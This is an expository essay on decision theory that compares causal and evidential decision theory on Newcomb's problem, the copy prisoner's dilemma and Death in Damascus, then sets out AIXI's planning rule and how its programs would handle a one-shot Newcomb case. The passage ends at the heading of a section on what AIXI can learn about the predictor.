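# The agent's own action as a free variable: causal decision theory, AIXI and forward-in-time causal models

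## Newcomb's problem and what the dispute is about

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its options will lead to. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the action with the best expected effects. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the action with the best expected outcome given that the agent takes it. The two theories usually lead to the same choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, studying for an exam is both a cause of passing and a sign that one will pass. The theories can lead to different choices when an action is a sign of something good that it does not help cause.

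On either view, the agent has to suppose each of its actions in turn and work out what would follow. In CDT the supposed action is a free variable: the model lets it take any value without tracing its causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, treats actions similarly. It plans over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and is itself uncomputable. Its actions enter the modeled world as inputs from outside, and the world returns a stream of percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward. Critics say that both theories are wrong about what the agent controls, and that the mistake becomes apparent when something in the world predicts or duplicates the agent, as in Newcomb's problem, the standard example.

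### Two boxes, two calculations

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing).

A predictor is a system that forecasts the agent's choice and fixes part of the payoff accordingly. Before the agent chooses, the predictor has put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows this and knows how reliable the predictor is. Nozick described the forecasts only as almost certainly correct. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses an example in which the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases.

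| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist conditions on the act, that is, works out how much money to expect given that the agent makes each choice:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

A causal decision theorist holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, because nothing the agent does now can change them. Let q be the agent's probability that this box is full. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The table shows the same $1,000 advantage in every column, which is why decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates.

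Both sides calculate correctly. Each adds up payoffs weighted by the probabilities of states of the world, but according to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, EDT requires states that are probabilistically independent of the act, while CDT requires states that are causally independent of it. The states "full" and "empty" are causally but not probabilistically independent of the act. If we relabel the columns "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", the states become probabilistically independent of the act, since the probability of a right forecast is 99% whatever the agent does. They are no longer causally independent, because the act helps to make the forecast right or wrong. Neither row dominates in the relabelled table, since one-boxing pays more if the forecast is right ($1,000,000 against $1,000) and two-boxing pays more if it is wrong ($1,001,000 against nothing).

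Conditioning on the act favors one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever way the agent chooses, the expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing is ahead when p exceeds 0.5005, and at p = 0.51 it leads by $19,000. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) gives a more general condition that allows the predictor's reliability to differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. The average of its reliability given one-boxing and its reliability given two-boxing must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001.

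Lewis's version also guards against a misreading of "right 99% of the time". In Newcomb's problem, the 99% has to hold for each choice separately. A forecaster who always predicts two-boxing would be right 99% of the time in a population where 99% of people two-box. But the forecaster's reliability would be 1 given two-boxing and 0 given one-boxing, which averages to one half. Nobody would have a reason to leave the $1,000 behind because of that record.

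### Why the arithmetic does not end the argument

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle only because of the predictor. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) start with a case that has no predictor, just two sealed boxes and a choice that cannot change what is in them. In that case, the obvious choice is to take both. Two-boxers think adding a predictor doesn't change this, because the predictor has already acted by the time the agent chooses. One-boxers think it does, because the agents who take one box are the ones who get the million.

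Two-boxers accept that last fact and expect to find the opaque box empty. Robert Stalnaker argued in *Letter to David Lewis* (1980, written in 1972) that an agent who has taken both boxes should bet that the million is missing. Had the agent taken one box, it would have been rational to bet that the million was there, but by choosing differently the agent "could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

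One-boxers ask why two-boxers are not rich if they are so rational. Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the riches were reserved for the irrational. He quoted the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who concluded that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point at issue. The one-boxers' complaint also assumes a disputed point, that the average winnings of the two groups are the right thing to compare. Nozick singled out a letter on this from the economist William Bamberger in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), when Gardner handed over his *Scientific American* column to Nozick. Bamberger said that one-boxers ought to compare what one given person would get from each option. Comparing the groups amounts to conditioning on the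 act, which causal decision theorists already reject as a guide to choice.

The rest of the mail did not settle the dispute either. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or denied that the case was possible.

### Common causes and causal graphs

Nozick used another case to argue for taking both boxes. A man knows that his father was either S, who carried a dominant gene for a fatal disease, or T, who did not. Anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a leaning toward scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing to be an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and few would disagree. The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father was but has no effect on it.

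The gene in this story is a common cause of the disease and the leaning toward scholarship, so the two go together although neither affects the other. A causal graph shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(A = a) for setting the variable A to the value a. An intervention changes what is downstream of the variable and leaves everything upstream as it was. If someone forced the man into baseball, his genes would stay the same, and so would his chance of the disease.

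MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem in the same way, adding a variable for the agent's disposition, the earlier state that produces its action and that a predictor can read. Arrows run from the disposition to both the prediction and the choice, and from each of those to the payoff. In this graph, an agent that conditions on one-boxing learns something about its disposition, and therefore about the prediction, so it expects the million. If the agent instead intervenes on its choice, it cuts the arrow from the disposition to the choice, learns nothing about the prediction, and takes the extra $1,000.

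The physicists David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that the one-boxer and the two-boxer are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor controls how the forecast depends on the choice, and the agent controls only how probable each choice is. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor controls how probable each forecast is, and the agent's choice is statistically independent of the forecast. They prove that the two games can't be combined without restricting what the players can choose. For example, if the forecast is 99% reliable given either choice, the choice can be independent of the forecast only when the agent is certain to make one particular choice.

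The proof is sound, and it is a useful warning against taking one premise from each game. It resolves less than Wolpert and Benford claim, because the agent must still work out which game it is in, and that is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about. A single causal graph can also yield both verdicts without contradicting itself. The 99% figure applies to agents whose dispositions produce their choices, whereas an intervention represents a choice that nothing in the model produced, and MacDermott and colleagues note that the predictor must be unable to foresee it. Probability theory alone does not settle whether a deliberating agent may think of its own choice in that way.

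### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

In Newcomb's problem the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses, but a similar puzzle arises without any earlier prediction in a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the players are exact copies of one another, in separate rooms, facing the same choice and unable to communicate. With the payoffs that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) use in *Functional Decision Theory*, each player receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing.

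The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice replacing the prediction. An agent who is sure that its copy will choose as it does can expect $1,000,000 from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting. An agent who holds the copy's choice fixed gets $1,000 more by defecting than by cooperating, however likely the copy is to cooperate. EDT therefore favours cooperation and CDT favours defection.

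Lewis, whose own scenario had the same payoffs, argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. He held that the prediction can be made before, during or after the agent's choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. One good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same predicament and watch what it does. The other prisoner is such a replica, whether or not anyone watches. Lewis would defect even if he were certain that both prisoners would decide alike. Wolpert and Benford, who agree with him on little else, also find that the paradox remains when the prediction comes after the choice.

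Emil Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reports the objection that Lewis overlooks certain asymmetries in what the agents know. This may well count against the claim that every prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, but the two calculations give different answers for exact copies whether or not that claim is true. Humans seldom meet exact copies of themselves, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that others can duplicate or inspect a software agent's code.

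### Three separate questions

Arguments about these cases tend to run together three things that are worth keeping apart.

1. Do CDT and AIXI put the agent's control in the wrong place when they treat its action as a free variable?
2. Does one-boxing need backward causation, in which a later event causes an earlier one?
3. Can a forward-only causal model, in which every arrow runs from an earlier event to a later one, represent a predictor?

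Forward-only models seem able to represent predictors. In the graph that includes the agent's disposition, for example, the disposition comes before the prediction and the prediction before the choice. This doesn't settle what the agent controls, because conditioning and intervening on the same graph give opposite advice. If a critic of CDT objects that its models can't include a predictor, and a defender responds by drawing a graph with one, they still haven't addressed how the agent should use the graph.

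Evidential decision theorists will accept that one-boxing needs no backward causation, since they recommend it because of what the choice indicates about the prediction. Causal decision theorists can accept this too, and can argue that the absence of backward causation is exactly why one should take both boxes. Stalnaker called two-boxing the only rational choice on the explicit assumption that the case involves no backward causation. If the choice did cause the earlier prediction, an intervention on the choice would change the contents of the box, and CDT itself would favour one-boxing. Discovering such causation would therefore not refute CDT, but it would show that forward-only models of the case lack a causal arrow from the choice to the prediction.

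Even if the critics are right about control, they still have to say what the agent controls, and their answers differ in what they imply about time. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent controls the output of a mathematical function that it computes and the predictor has modelled. On their view, the choice does not change the prediction retroactively. Several of Nozick's correspondents thought instead that a working predictor might force us to reconsider whether causes can follow their effects. Someone who holds that forward-only causation is folk physics, an everyday picture that fundamental physics does not contain, has a further reason to distrust the two-boxer's model but still needs a rule for choosing. A verdict on CDT does not automatically apply to AIXI, because a causal decision theorist starts from a view of what causes what, whereas AIXI has to find the regularities in its percepts,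 including any that link its rewards to its own actions.

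## How causal decision theory treats the agent's own action

Causal decision theory (CDT) has several versions, all of which change the same quantity in the calculation used by evidential decision theory (EDT). EDT weights an outcome by P(S | A), the probability of the relevant state S given the act A. This probability reflects any evidence A provides about S, even when A has no effect on S. CDT replaces it with a probability for S on the supposition of A that excludes such merely evidential connections, and its versions differ in how they define that probability.

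### Counterfactuals and dependency hypotheses

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, took the probability from conditionals, as Stalnaker had proposed in his letter to Lewis:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A and S)

The sum runs over the possible states, u is the utility of an outcome, and A □→ S is the conditional "if the agent were to do A, S would hold". On Stalnaker's account, the conditional is true if S holds in the nearest possible world in which the agent does A. In Newcomb's problem the box is already full or empty, so "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" is true exactly when the million is there, and the same holds for the conditional about taking both boxes. Each conditional therefore has the probability q that the box is full, and the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher.

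This depends on how one reads the conditional. Someone could reason that if she took one box, she would have been the sort of person the predictor expected to take one box, and so the million would be there. That is a backtracking counterfactual, which supposes a different past to account for a different present, and the theory has to exclude it. Ellery Eells objected in 1982 that the theory then gets its answer for the wrong reason. He argued that the right reason is that the act has no influence on the state, and that the equal probabilities of the conditionals only follow from this, given a suitable theory of conditionals. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, agrees and adds that most people who ignore such correlations between act and state have no view about the semantics of counterfactuals.

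The formula can also break down when outcomes depend on chance. If nobody flips a coin, it may be true neither that it would have landed heads if flipped nor that it would have landed tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the probabilities of the two conditionals then need not add up to one.

Lewis avoided both difficulties, at least on paper, by putting the causal information into the states. A dependency hypothesis, K, spells out in complete detail which of the things that matter to the agent its present act can affect, which it cannot, and how. The formula is

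U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

where V is the value of doing A if K is true. Two such hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem, one for a full opaque box and one for an empty one, and each fixes what either choice would pay. Where outcomes depend on chance, K gives the chances: according to *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis denied that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have had, but thought there was a fact about how likely each outcome would have been.

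The agent's act cannot influence which dependency hypothesis, K, is true. Lewis argued for this by contradiction. If the act did have such influence, there would be a fuller hypothesis describing how the agent's acts alter the dependencies, and this fuller hypothesis would hold whatever the agent did. So the agent would have no influence over which hypothesis is true.

Stern credits the philosopher James Joyce with the objection that nobody can entertain a hypothesis as detailed as this. Lewis suggested that ordinary counterfactuals could stand in for sets of these hypotheses, but that brings back Eells's objection. *Cheating Death in Damascus* objects instead that the hypotheses CDT admits are systematically impoverished. If that is right, the problem is what CDT counts as dependence on an act, and the formula could stay as it is.

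Lewis thought that the versions of CDT available at the time differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this view too conciliatory, and Armendt, who counts four versions, calls their differences philosophically significant. The versions agree about Newcomb's problem, so for most of what follows, the choice between them matters less than what each assumes about the act.

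### Deleting the act's own factor

The interventionist version replaces conditionals with operations on a causal graph. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, traces it from a 1994 paper by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour through Pearl and Christopher Hitchcock to Stern. Pearl's rule is

U(a) = Σ P(y | do(A = a)) × V(y)

where y ranges over outcomes. To see what do(A = a) does in Newcomb's problem, take the graph from disposition to action and forecast, and from those two to the payoff. Let D be the disposition, A the action, F the forecast and M the money. Each variable contributes one factor, its probability given its direct causes:

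P(d, a, f, m) = P(d) × P(a | d) × P(f | d) × P(m | a, f)

Arbital's *Causal decision theories* gives the general rule for an intervention, usually called the truncated factorization, which is to multiply all the factors except the one for the variable that the intervention sets.

1. Strike out P(a | d), which describes how the disposition produces the action, and put the chosen value a into what remains. This leaves P(d) × P(f | d) × P(m | a, f).
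2. Add up over the possible amounts of money. For any given action and forecast their probabilities sum to 1, so the last factor drops out and leaves P(d) × P(f | d).
3. Add up over dispositions. The sum of P(d) × P(f | d) is just P(f), the probability that the forecast had before the intervention.

The chosen action a appears only in the factor dropped at step 2, so it cannot affect the forecast. An agent that conditions on the action keeps P(a | d) and uses it to update the probability of the disposition from P(d) to P(d | a), which also changes the forecast's probability.

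Suppose that two thirds of agents have a disposition to one-box, that the disposition always produces the matching action unless someone intervenes, and that the forecast matches the disposition 99% of the time. The prior probability of a full box is 2/3 × 0.99 + 1/3 × 0.01, or about 0.663. Conditioning on one-boxing raises this to 0.99, and conditioning on two-boxing lowers it to 0.01. Intervening on the action leaves it at 0.663 either way, so one-boxing is worth about $663,333 and two-boxing about $664,333. After the intervention, the predictor still predicts dispositions with 99% accuracy, but its forecast matches the action only 66% of the time if the agent sets the action to one-boxing, and 34% if the agent sets it to two-boxing. Critics of CDT find this hard to accept because the problem stipulates a reliable predictor.

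### Four meanings of "free"

Whether the action in these calculations is "free" depends on what the word means. It can mean at least four things.

After the surgery, A has no parents, meaning that no arrow in the altered diagram runs into it. The interventionist version requires this by construction. Gibbard and Harper use no diagram, but their ban on backtracking serves the same purpose, as does Lewis's rule that P(K) stays the same whichever act one supposes.

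None of the three formulas multiplies anything by the probability of the act, so the final sum can be computed without it. This doesn't imply that the agent must not assign a probability to its own act.

No version of causal decision theory (CDT) requires the agent's action to be undetermined by the past and the laws of nature. *Decision and foreknowledge* sets out CDT while taking facts about the future to be as fixed as facts about the past. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) describes a deterministic decision procedure that will return option b but still has to work out what would follow from option c. The agent does not yet know that it will return b, so c is open as far as it can tell, even though c is physically impossible. Whether one can suppose c while holding both the past and deterministic laws fixed is a separate problem. Philosophers who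 analyze causation in terms of manipulation once relied on the notion of a free action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues that this notion cannot play the central role in such an analysis, and introduces interventions to replace it.

All the versions require the action to be under the agent's control, since that is what makes it an option. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Stern quotes at length, illustrated this kind of control with a version of Newcomb's problem in which it is missing. In this version, someone thinks that if the opaque box is empty, he will try to take only that box and find himself taking both. There is no point in his asking what to do, because deciding makes no difference to what he does. But someone who merely thinks that a psychologist already knows his choice will still do whatever he decides to do, and he still has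 to decide.

| | No parents in the altered model | No probability for the act | Not determined by past and laws | Under the agent's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals | No graph, but no backtracking | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Lewis's dependency hypotheses | No graph, but P(K) is the same for every act | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Interventions | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

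### Must the agent think its act is uncaused?

A common objection to CDT confuses two of these senses. The surgery removes every arrow into the action, and critics infer that an agent following CDT must believe that nothing caused its action. Since something did cause it, they conclude that the agent is reasoning from a falsehood.

The reply is that the surgery defines a supposition, which specifies the facts the agent holds fixed while it compares options. The agent's beliefs are still those of the original graph, which keeps the arrow from disposition to action. The mathematics supports this reading. Vassend, following Hitchcock, points out that do(A = a) is not an event in the original probability space, so the agent has no probability for it and cannot learn that it has happened. The notation P(y | do(A = a)) is misleading because it looks like ordinary conditioning.

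An example from Arbital shows the difference between updating on an action and supposing a different one. A parasite makes people enjoy petting cats. In one experiment, 20% of the people who pet a certain kitten carry the parasite, against 10% of those who don't, and the kitten cannot infect anyone. An agent following CDT decides to pet the kitten. When it notices its decision, it raises its estimate that it is infected to 20%, which it could not reasonably do if it thought its decision had no causes. It also thinks the figure would still be 20% if it now held back, so it has no reason to hold back. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes the theory more fairly when it objects that a CDT agent *cares* only about an act's effects and not about its causes, since an agent can ignore those causes without denying that they exist.

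So the charge fails as stated, but in some cases the supposition harms the agent as much as a false belief would. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. Whichever city he leans toward, the other looks safer, so a causal decision theorist may have him choose at random with equal chances. Arbital reports Yudkowsky's observation that at the moment of choosing, the man calculates as if he had a 50% chance of surviving, because the supposed action cannot correlate with anything in the background. Offered a $1 ticket that pays $10 if he lives, he buys it as part of his choice, then wants to sell it back as soon as he has chosen. A defender of CDT can say that the man never believed the 50%, but he has still paid for the ticket, and the defender must justify evaluating acts under a supposition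 that leads him to buy it.

### When is a choice an intervention?

Meek and Glymour's account of interventions includes a belief that can be false. *Conditioning and Intervening* contrasts conditioning on an event E with conditioning on I, an action to bring E about. As Stern explains the method, one adds a variable I to the graph, with an arrow into the act variable A. One value of I sets A to one-boxing, another sets it to two-boxing, and a third leaves A to its usual causes. No arrow runs from the disposition to I, and I affects other variables only through A.

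Stern then relies on the causal Markov condition, a standard assumption in causal modeling. It says that each variable is probabilistically independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. It follows that I is independent of the forecast, because every path between them runs through a variable where two arrows meet, either the action or the payoff. Such a variable blocks the path unless one conditions on it or on something it affects. The agent can therefore condition on "I intervene to take one box" in the ordinary way and get the same result as the surgery. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, likewise defends the thesis that post-intervention probabilities can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind. This is compatible with Vassend's point if one conditions on something that the original space left out.

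An agent that treats its act as an intervention still thinks the act has a cause, since an intervention is itself a cause. But the agent assumes that this cause is unconnected to the disposition that the predictor read.

Meek and Glymour concluded that causal and evidential decision theorists may share one rule, maximizing ordinary conditional expected utility, and disagree about a matter of fact. Causal decision theorists think that an intervention occurs when someone decides, so they condition on the intervention, while evidential decision theorists think it doesn't and condition on the act. Hitchcock (2016) extended this proposal to decisions involving crystal balls and time travelers.

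Pearl holds that agents should see themselves as intervening whenever they face a genuine choice. This is plausible in ordinary cases, such as Stern's example of Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but her plan to dye her skin has nothing to do with her iron levels, so it would be silly for her to expect fatigue after dyeing it.

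With some predictors, it is less plausible that the agent's choice is an intervention. Suppose the forecast matches the act in every possible case, not just in every case so far. Stern argues that nothing can then set the act independently of the disposition, because if something could, there would be a possible case in which forecast and act differed. An agent who knows this should not count its choice as an intervention, though it could still have intervened earlier, on the disposition itself. A fallible predictor can put the agent in the same position. If the predictor is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates, the agent cannot make itself an exception by deliberating. Stern thinks the evidential calculation is right here. It gives an expected $950,000 for one box and $51,000 for two.

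An agent often does not know whether it is intervening. One simple approach is to average the two calculations, weighting them by c, the agent's confidence that its choice is an intervention. With a predictor that is right 95% of the time, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing if the agent is intervening and, on average, $899,000 less if it is not. Two-boxing therefore has the higher expected value only if c exceeds 899/900, or about 99.9%, so even slight doubt that the choice is an intervention favors one-boxing.

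Stern rejects the simple average because it treats all failures to intervene alike. Moriah might suspect that her choice comes from an obsession with Halloween, without suspecting for a moment that it comes from iron deficiency, yet the average would make her worry about fatigue anyway. His own rule replaces do(A = a) with the agent's *intention* to do a:

U(a) = Σ P(K) × V(I = iₐ, K)

Here iₐ is the intention to do a, and each K is a causal graph together with the chances of its variables. Some graphs may have an arrow from the disposition to the intention. The agent then accounts for exactly those correlations that might run through its decision.

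The philosopher Andy Egan raised a well-known problem for CDT. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like them dead as long as she is not one of them, but she believes that only a psychopath would press the button. If she treats pressing as an intervention and thinks she is unlikely to be a psychopath, it follows that she should press. Most philosophers think she should not, and Stern's rule also implies that she should not. In another case, a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking does no harm. Nearly all philosophers would say that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, but Stern's rule may give her a reason to abstain, as long as she thinks the gene might be influencing her decision. Stern accepts this consequence and tries to explain the opposing intuition away.

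Pearl and others reply that an agent who cannot intervene has no decision to make. Dummett's answer, that the agent does not know what she will do and will do what she decides, applies again.

Meek and Glymour's redescription fits Pearl, who two-boxes because he takes choices to be interventions, but it does not fit Lewis. Lewis would defect even if he were certain that both prisoners would decide alike, so he was not relying on his choice being independent of whatever the prisoners share. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Howard Sobel for the similar view that Newcomb's problem keeps its character even when the prediction is certain to be accurate. Lewis and Sobel could accept every causal fact that an evidential decision theorist asserts and still take both boxes, because they disagree with the evidential decision theorist about which supposition should guide choice.

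### Probabilities for one's own acts

Some philosophers hold that an agent cannot have probabilities for the options it is deliberating about. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that an adequate decision model should contain no such probabilities. We measure how strongly people believe something by the odds at which they will bet on it, but a bet on one's own act is also a reason to perform it. Someone offered good odds that she will go for a walk may go for a walk to win the bet. Isaac Levi argued that an agent cannot predict its choice while deliberating about it. If an agent is sure that it will choose what it judges best, and knows which option that is, it must give the other options probability zero and so no longer regards them as open.

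Joyce and Alan Hájek both hold that an agent can have beliefs about what it will do while it is deliberating. Joyce argues that the agent is entitled to revise these beliefs as it makes up its mind, because its decision is the best evidence about its act, and that having them does not close off any options. In reply to the betting argument, Hájek's side can say that a belief may exist even if bets are a poor way to measure it. People also regularly estimate their own future choices, and it would be odd if these estimates vanished whenever deliberation began and came back when it ended.

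Joyce and Hájek seem to be right. Levi's argument applies only to an agent that already knows how its deliberation will end, and most deliberating agents do not. In Newcomb's problem, it is also hard to avoid assigning the act a probability. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.663 to the box being full and thinks the predictor is 99% reliable whichever act the agent chooses. By the rules of probability, 0.663 must be the average of 0.99 and 0.01, weighted by the probabilities of one-boxing and two-boxing, so the agent must give one-boxing a probability of about two thirds. An agent with no probability for its act has to give up either its probability for the box or its view of the predictor's reliability.

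This hardly affects what CDT recommends in the plain Newcomb problem, since two-boxing is better whatever the probability of a full box. It matters when no option dominates, as in a version on Arbital that adds a tax. The agent faces an infallible predictor and pays 50% tax on its winnings unless it also chooses to pay a $900 fee. A two-boxer who pays the fee ends up with $1,000,100 if the opaque box is full and $100 if it is empty. Without the fee, the amounts are $500,500 and $500. The fee is worth paying if the probability of a full box exceeds 0.0008. An agent that bases this probability on a population in which two thirds of people one-box will therefore take both boxes, pay the fee and end up with $100. If it had first taken account of its own inclination to two-box, it would have expected an empty box, skipped the fee and ended up with $500.

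The obvious repair is for the agent to notice which act it is inclined to choose, update its beliefs about the box, and recalculate until its choice settles. Joyce has extended CDT to unstable cases such as Death in Damascus, where the calculation never settles on a single city. This kind of repair requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own acts, so a causal decision theorist who adopts it cannot also follow Spohn and Levi, who reject such probabilities.

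Stern argues that assigning probabilities to acts creates a problem for Pearl. For example, an agent might be certain that her intervention and some earlier condition are causally independent, but give equal probability to two hypotheses about their chances. On one hypothesis, the chance that she intervenes is 0.2 and the chance of the condition is 0.4. On the other, they are 0.8 and 0.6. The two are independent on each hypothesis but correlated in her overall probabilities. If she learns that she has intervened, the hypothesis with the higher chances becomes more likely, and her probability for the condition rises from 0.5 to 0.56. So if she conditions on her intervention, as Pearl's rule seems to require, a correlation that she knows to be non-causal affects her choice. Stern instead calculates the act's value under each hypothesis and then averages the results. The objection has less force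 if do(A = a) means deleting the factor for her act, since the condition then keeps its probability of 0.5.

Vassend's argument for CDT concerns what the prior probability describes. Suppose your computer works most of the time, you know nothing about repairing computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. You can fiddle with it in one of two ways or go to the movies. Going to the movies will not change the chance that it works, and either kind of fiddling will lower it. These judgments seem plainly coherent, but Vassend argues that EDT cannot represent them. If the acts have probabilities, the overall probability that the computer works is a weighted average of its probabilities given each of the three acts. That average cannot equal the probability given going to the movies, because the other two are lower and have some weight. In CDT the prior describes the computer when nobody interferes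 with it, so the three judgments are consistent.

Newcomb's problem is harder to read in this way. The predictor has forecast what this agent will do, and the agent can judge what the forecast was only from what it knows about its own disposition and how agents like it behave. A causal decision theorist who allows probabilities for acts can expect to take one box with probability two thirds, say, and still treat the action as a free variable when comparing options. The formulas allow this. But when the agent works out what each option would bring, it deliberately sets aside what it knows about how its action will come about.

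## How AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world

A causal decision theorist sets aside what it knows about the causes of its actions, but AIXI has no such knowledge because none of the models it considers contain those causes. Hutter designed AIXI to answer how an agent can collect the most reward in an unknown world, a question that involves no predictor. According to his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the theory's only assumption about the environment is that it comes from a computable distribution.

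### The planning rule

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write out the rule by which AIXI chooses its action at step k when its life ends at step m:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. Here a, o and r are the action, observation and reward at each step. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

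The rule is easiest to read from right to left. Each program q is a hypothesis about everything outside the agent. It reads actions and prints percepts. Given one complete sequence of actions and percepts, the last sum adds up the weights of the programs that would print exactly those percepts in response to those actions. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) identifies this weighting as the universal prior of Ray Solomonoff, who devised it for predicting sequences. AIXI needs no separate rule for learning. As Hutter explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a program drops out once it is inconsistent with the history, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

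The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end. To its left, maxima over actions alternate with sums over percepts, in the order the agent will act and observe. Hutter compares this to minimax search in games. The order matters because the agent will have seen some percepts before it makes its later choices. Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random, and the agent then earns $1 for naming the color. The alternating rule values this game at $1. If all the maxima came before all the sums, the agent would choose its answer before seeing the lamp, and the game would be worth 50 cents.

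The programs in this formula are deterministic, so all of AIXI's uncertainty is about which program is running. Each program corresponds to one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, because it specifies what would follow from anything the agent might do. A program's weight is the same whichever action AIXI is evaluating, and the formula contains no term for the probability of an action.

Demski and Garrabrant call an agent like AIXI dualistic, meaning that it exists outside its environment and is linked to it only by input and output channels. They compare it to a video game player, who affects the game only through the controller and never has to think about himself. AIXI could not be inside any of the worlds it considers, since they are all computable and AIXI is not.

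### What a percept may depend on

The programs must also be chronological. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes this condition as a fixed order of exchange in which the program receives the action a₁ and returns the first percept, then receives a₂ and returns the second, and so on. Each percept can therefore depend on the current and earlier actions, but not on later ones.

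This restriction applies only to what a program prints, so it does not rule out backward causation. A program may leave the contents of a sealed box unset until it reads the agent's action, then print a percept in which the box has been full since the morning. The agent would receive the same percept if an accurate predictor had filled the box that morning.

### A one-shot Newcomb problem

Suppose AIXI faces Newcomb's problem once, at its last step, and only three programs have survived, far fewer than it would really consider. The tracking program sets the payoff according to the action. The other two fix the contents of the opaque box in advance.

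| | Tracking program | Fixed program, box full | Fixed program, box empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let w be the tracking program's share of the total weight, and let x be the average amount in the opaque box according to the two fixed programs. AIXI then compares:

- One-boxing: w × $1,000,000 + (1 − w) × x
- Two-boxing: w × $1,000 + (1 − w) × (x + $1,000)

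The expected payoff of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by w × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so AIXI takes one box when w exceeds 0.1%. How the remaining weight divides between full and empty doesn't matter. The threshold is low because one-boxing gains $999,000 if the tracking program is right and loses only $1,000 if it is wrong. A predictor that is right 99% of the time raises the threshold only slightly, to about 0.102%.

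The threshold can also be expressed as a difference in program length. If there were just one fixed program, AIXI would one-box when the tracking program was nine bits longer and two-box when it was ten bits longer. Hutter allows any reasonable choice of the machine U, and switching between two reasonable machines can easily change the difference in length between two programs by more than ten bits. If nothing in AIXI's history favors either kind of program, its decision may depend on the choice of U, which the theory leaves open.

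### What AIXI can learn about the predictor

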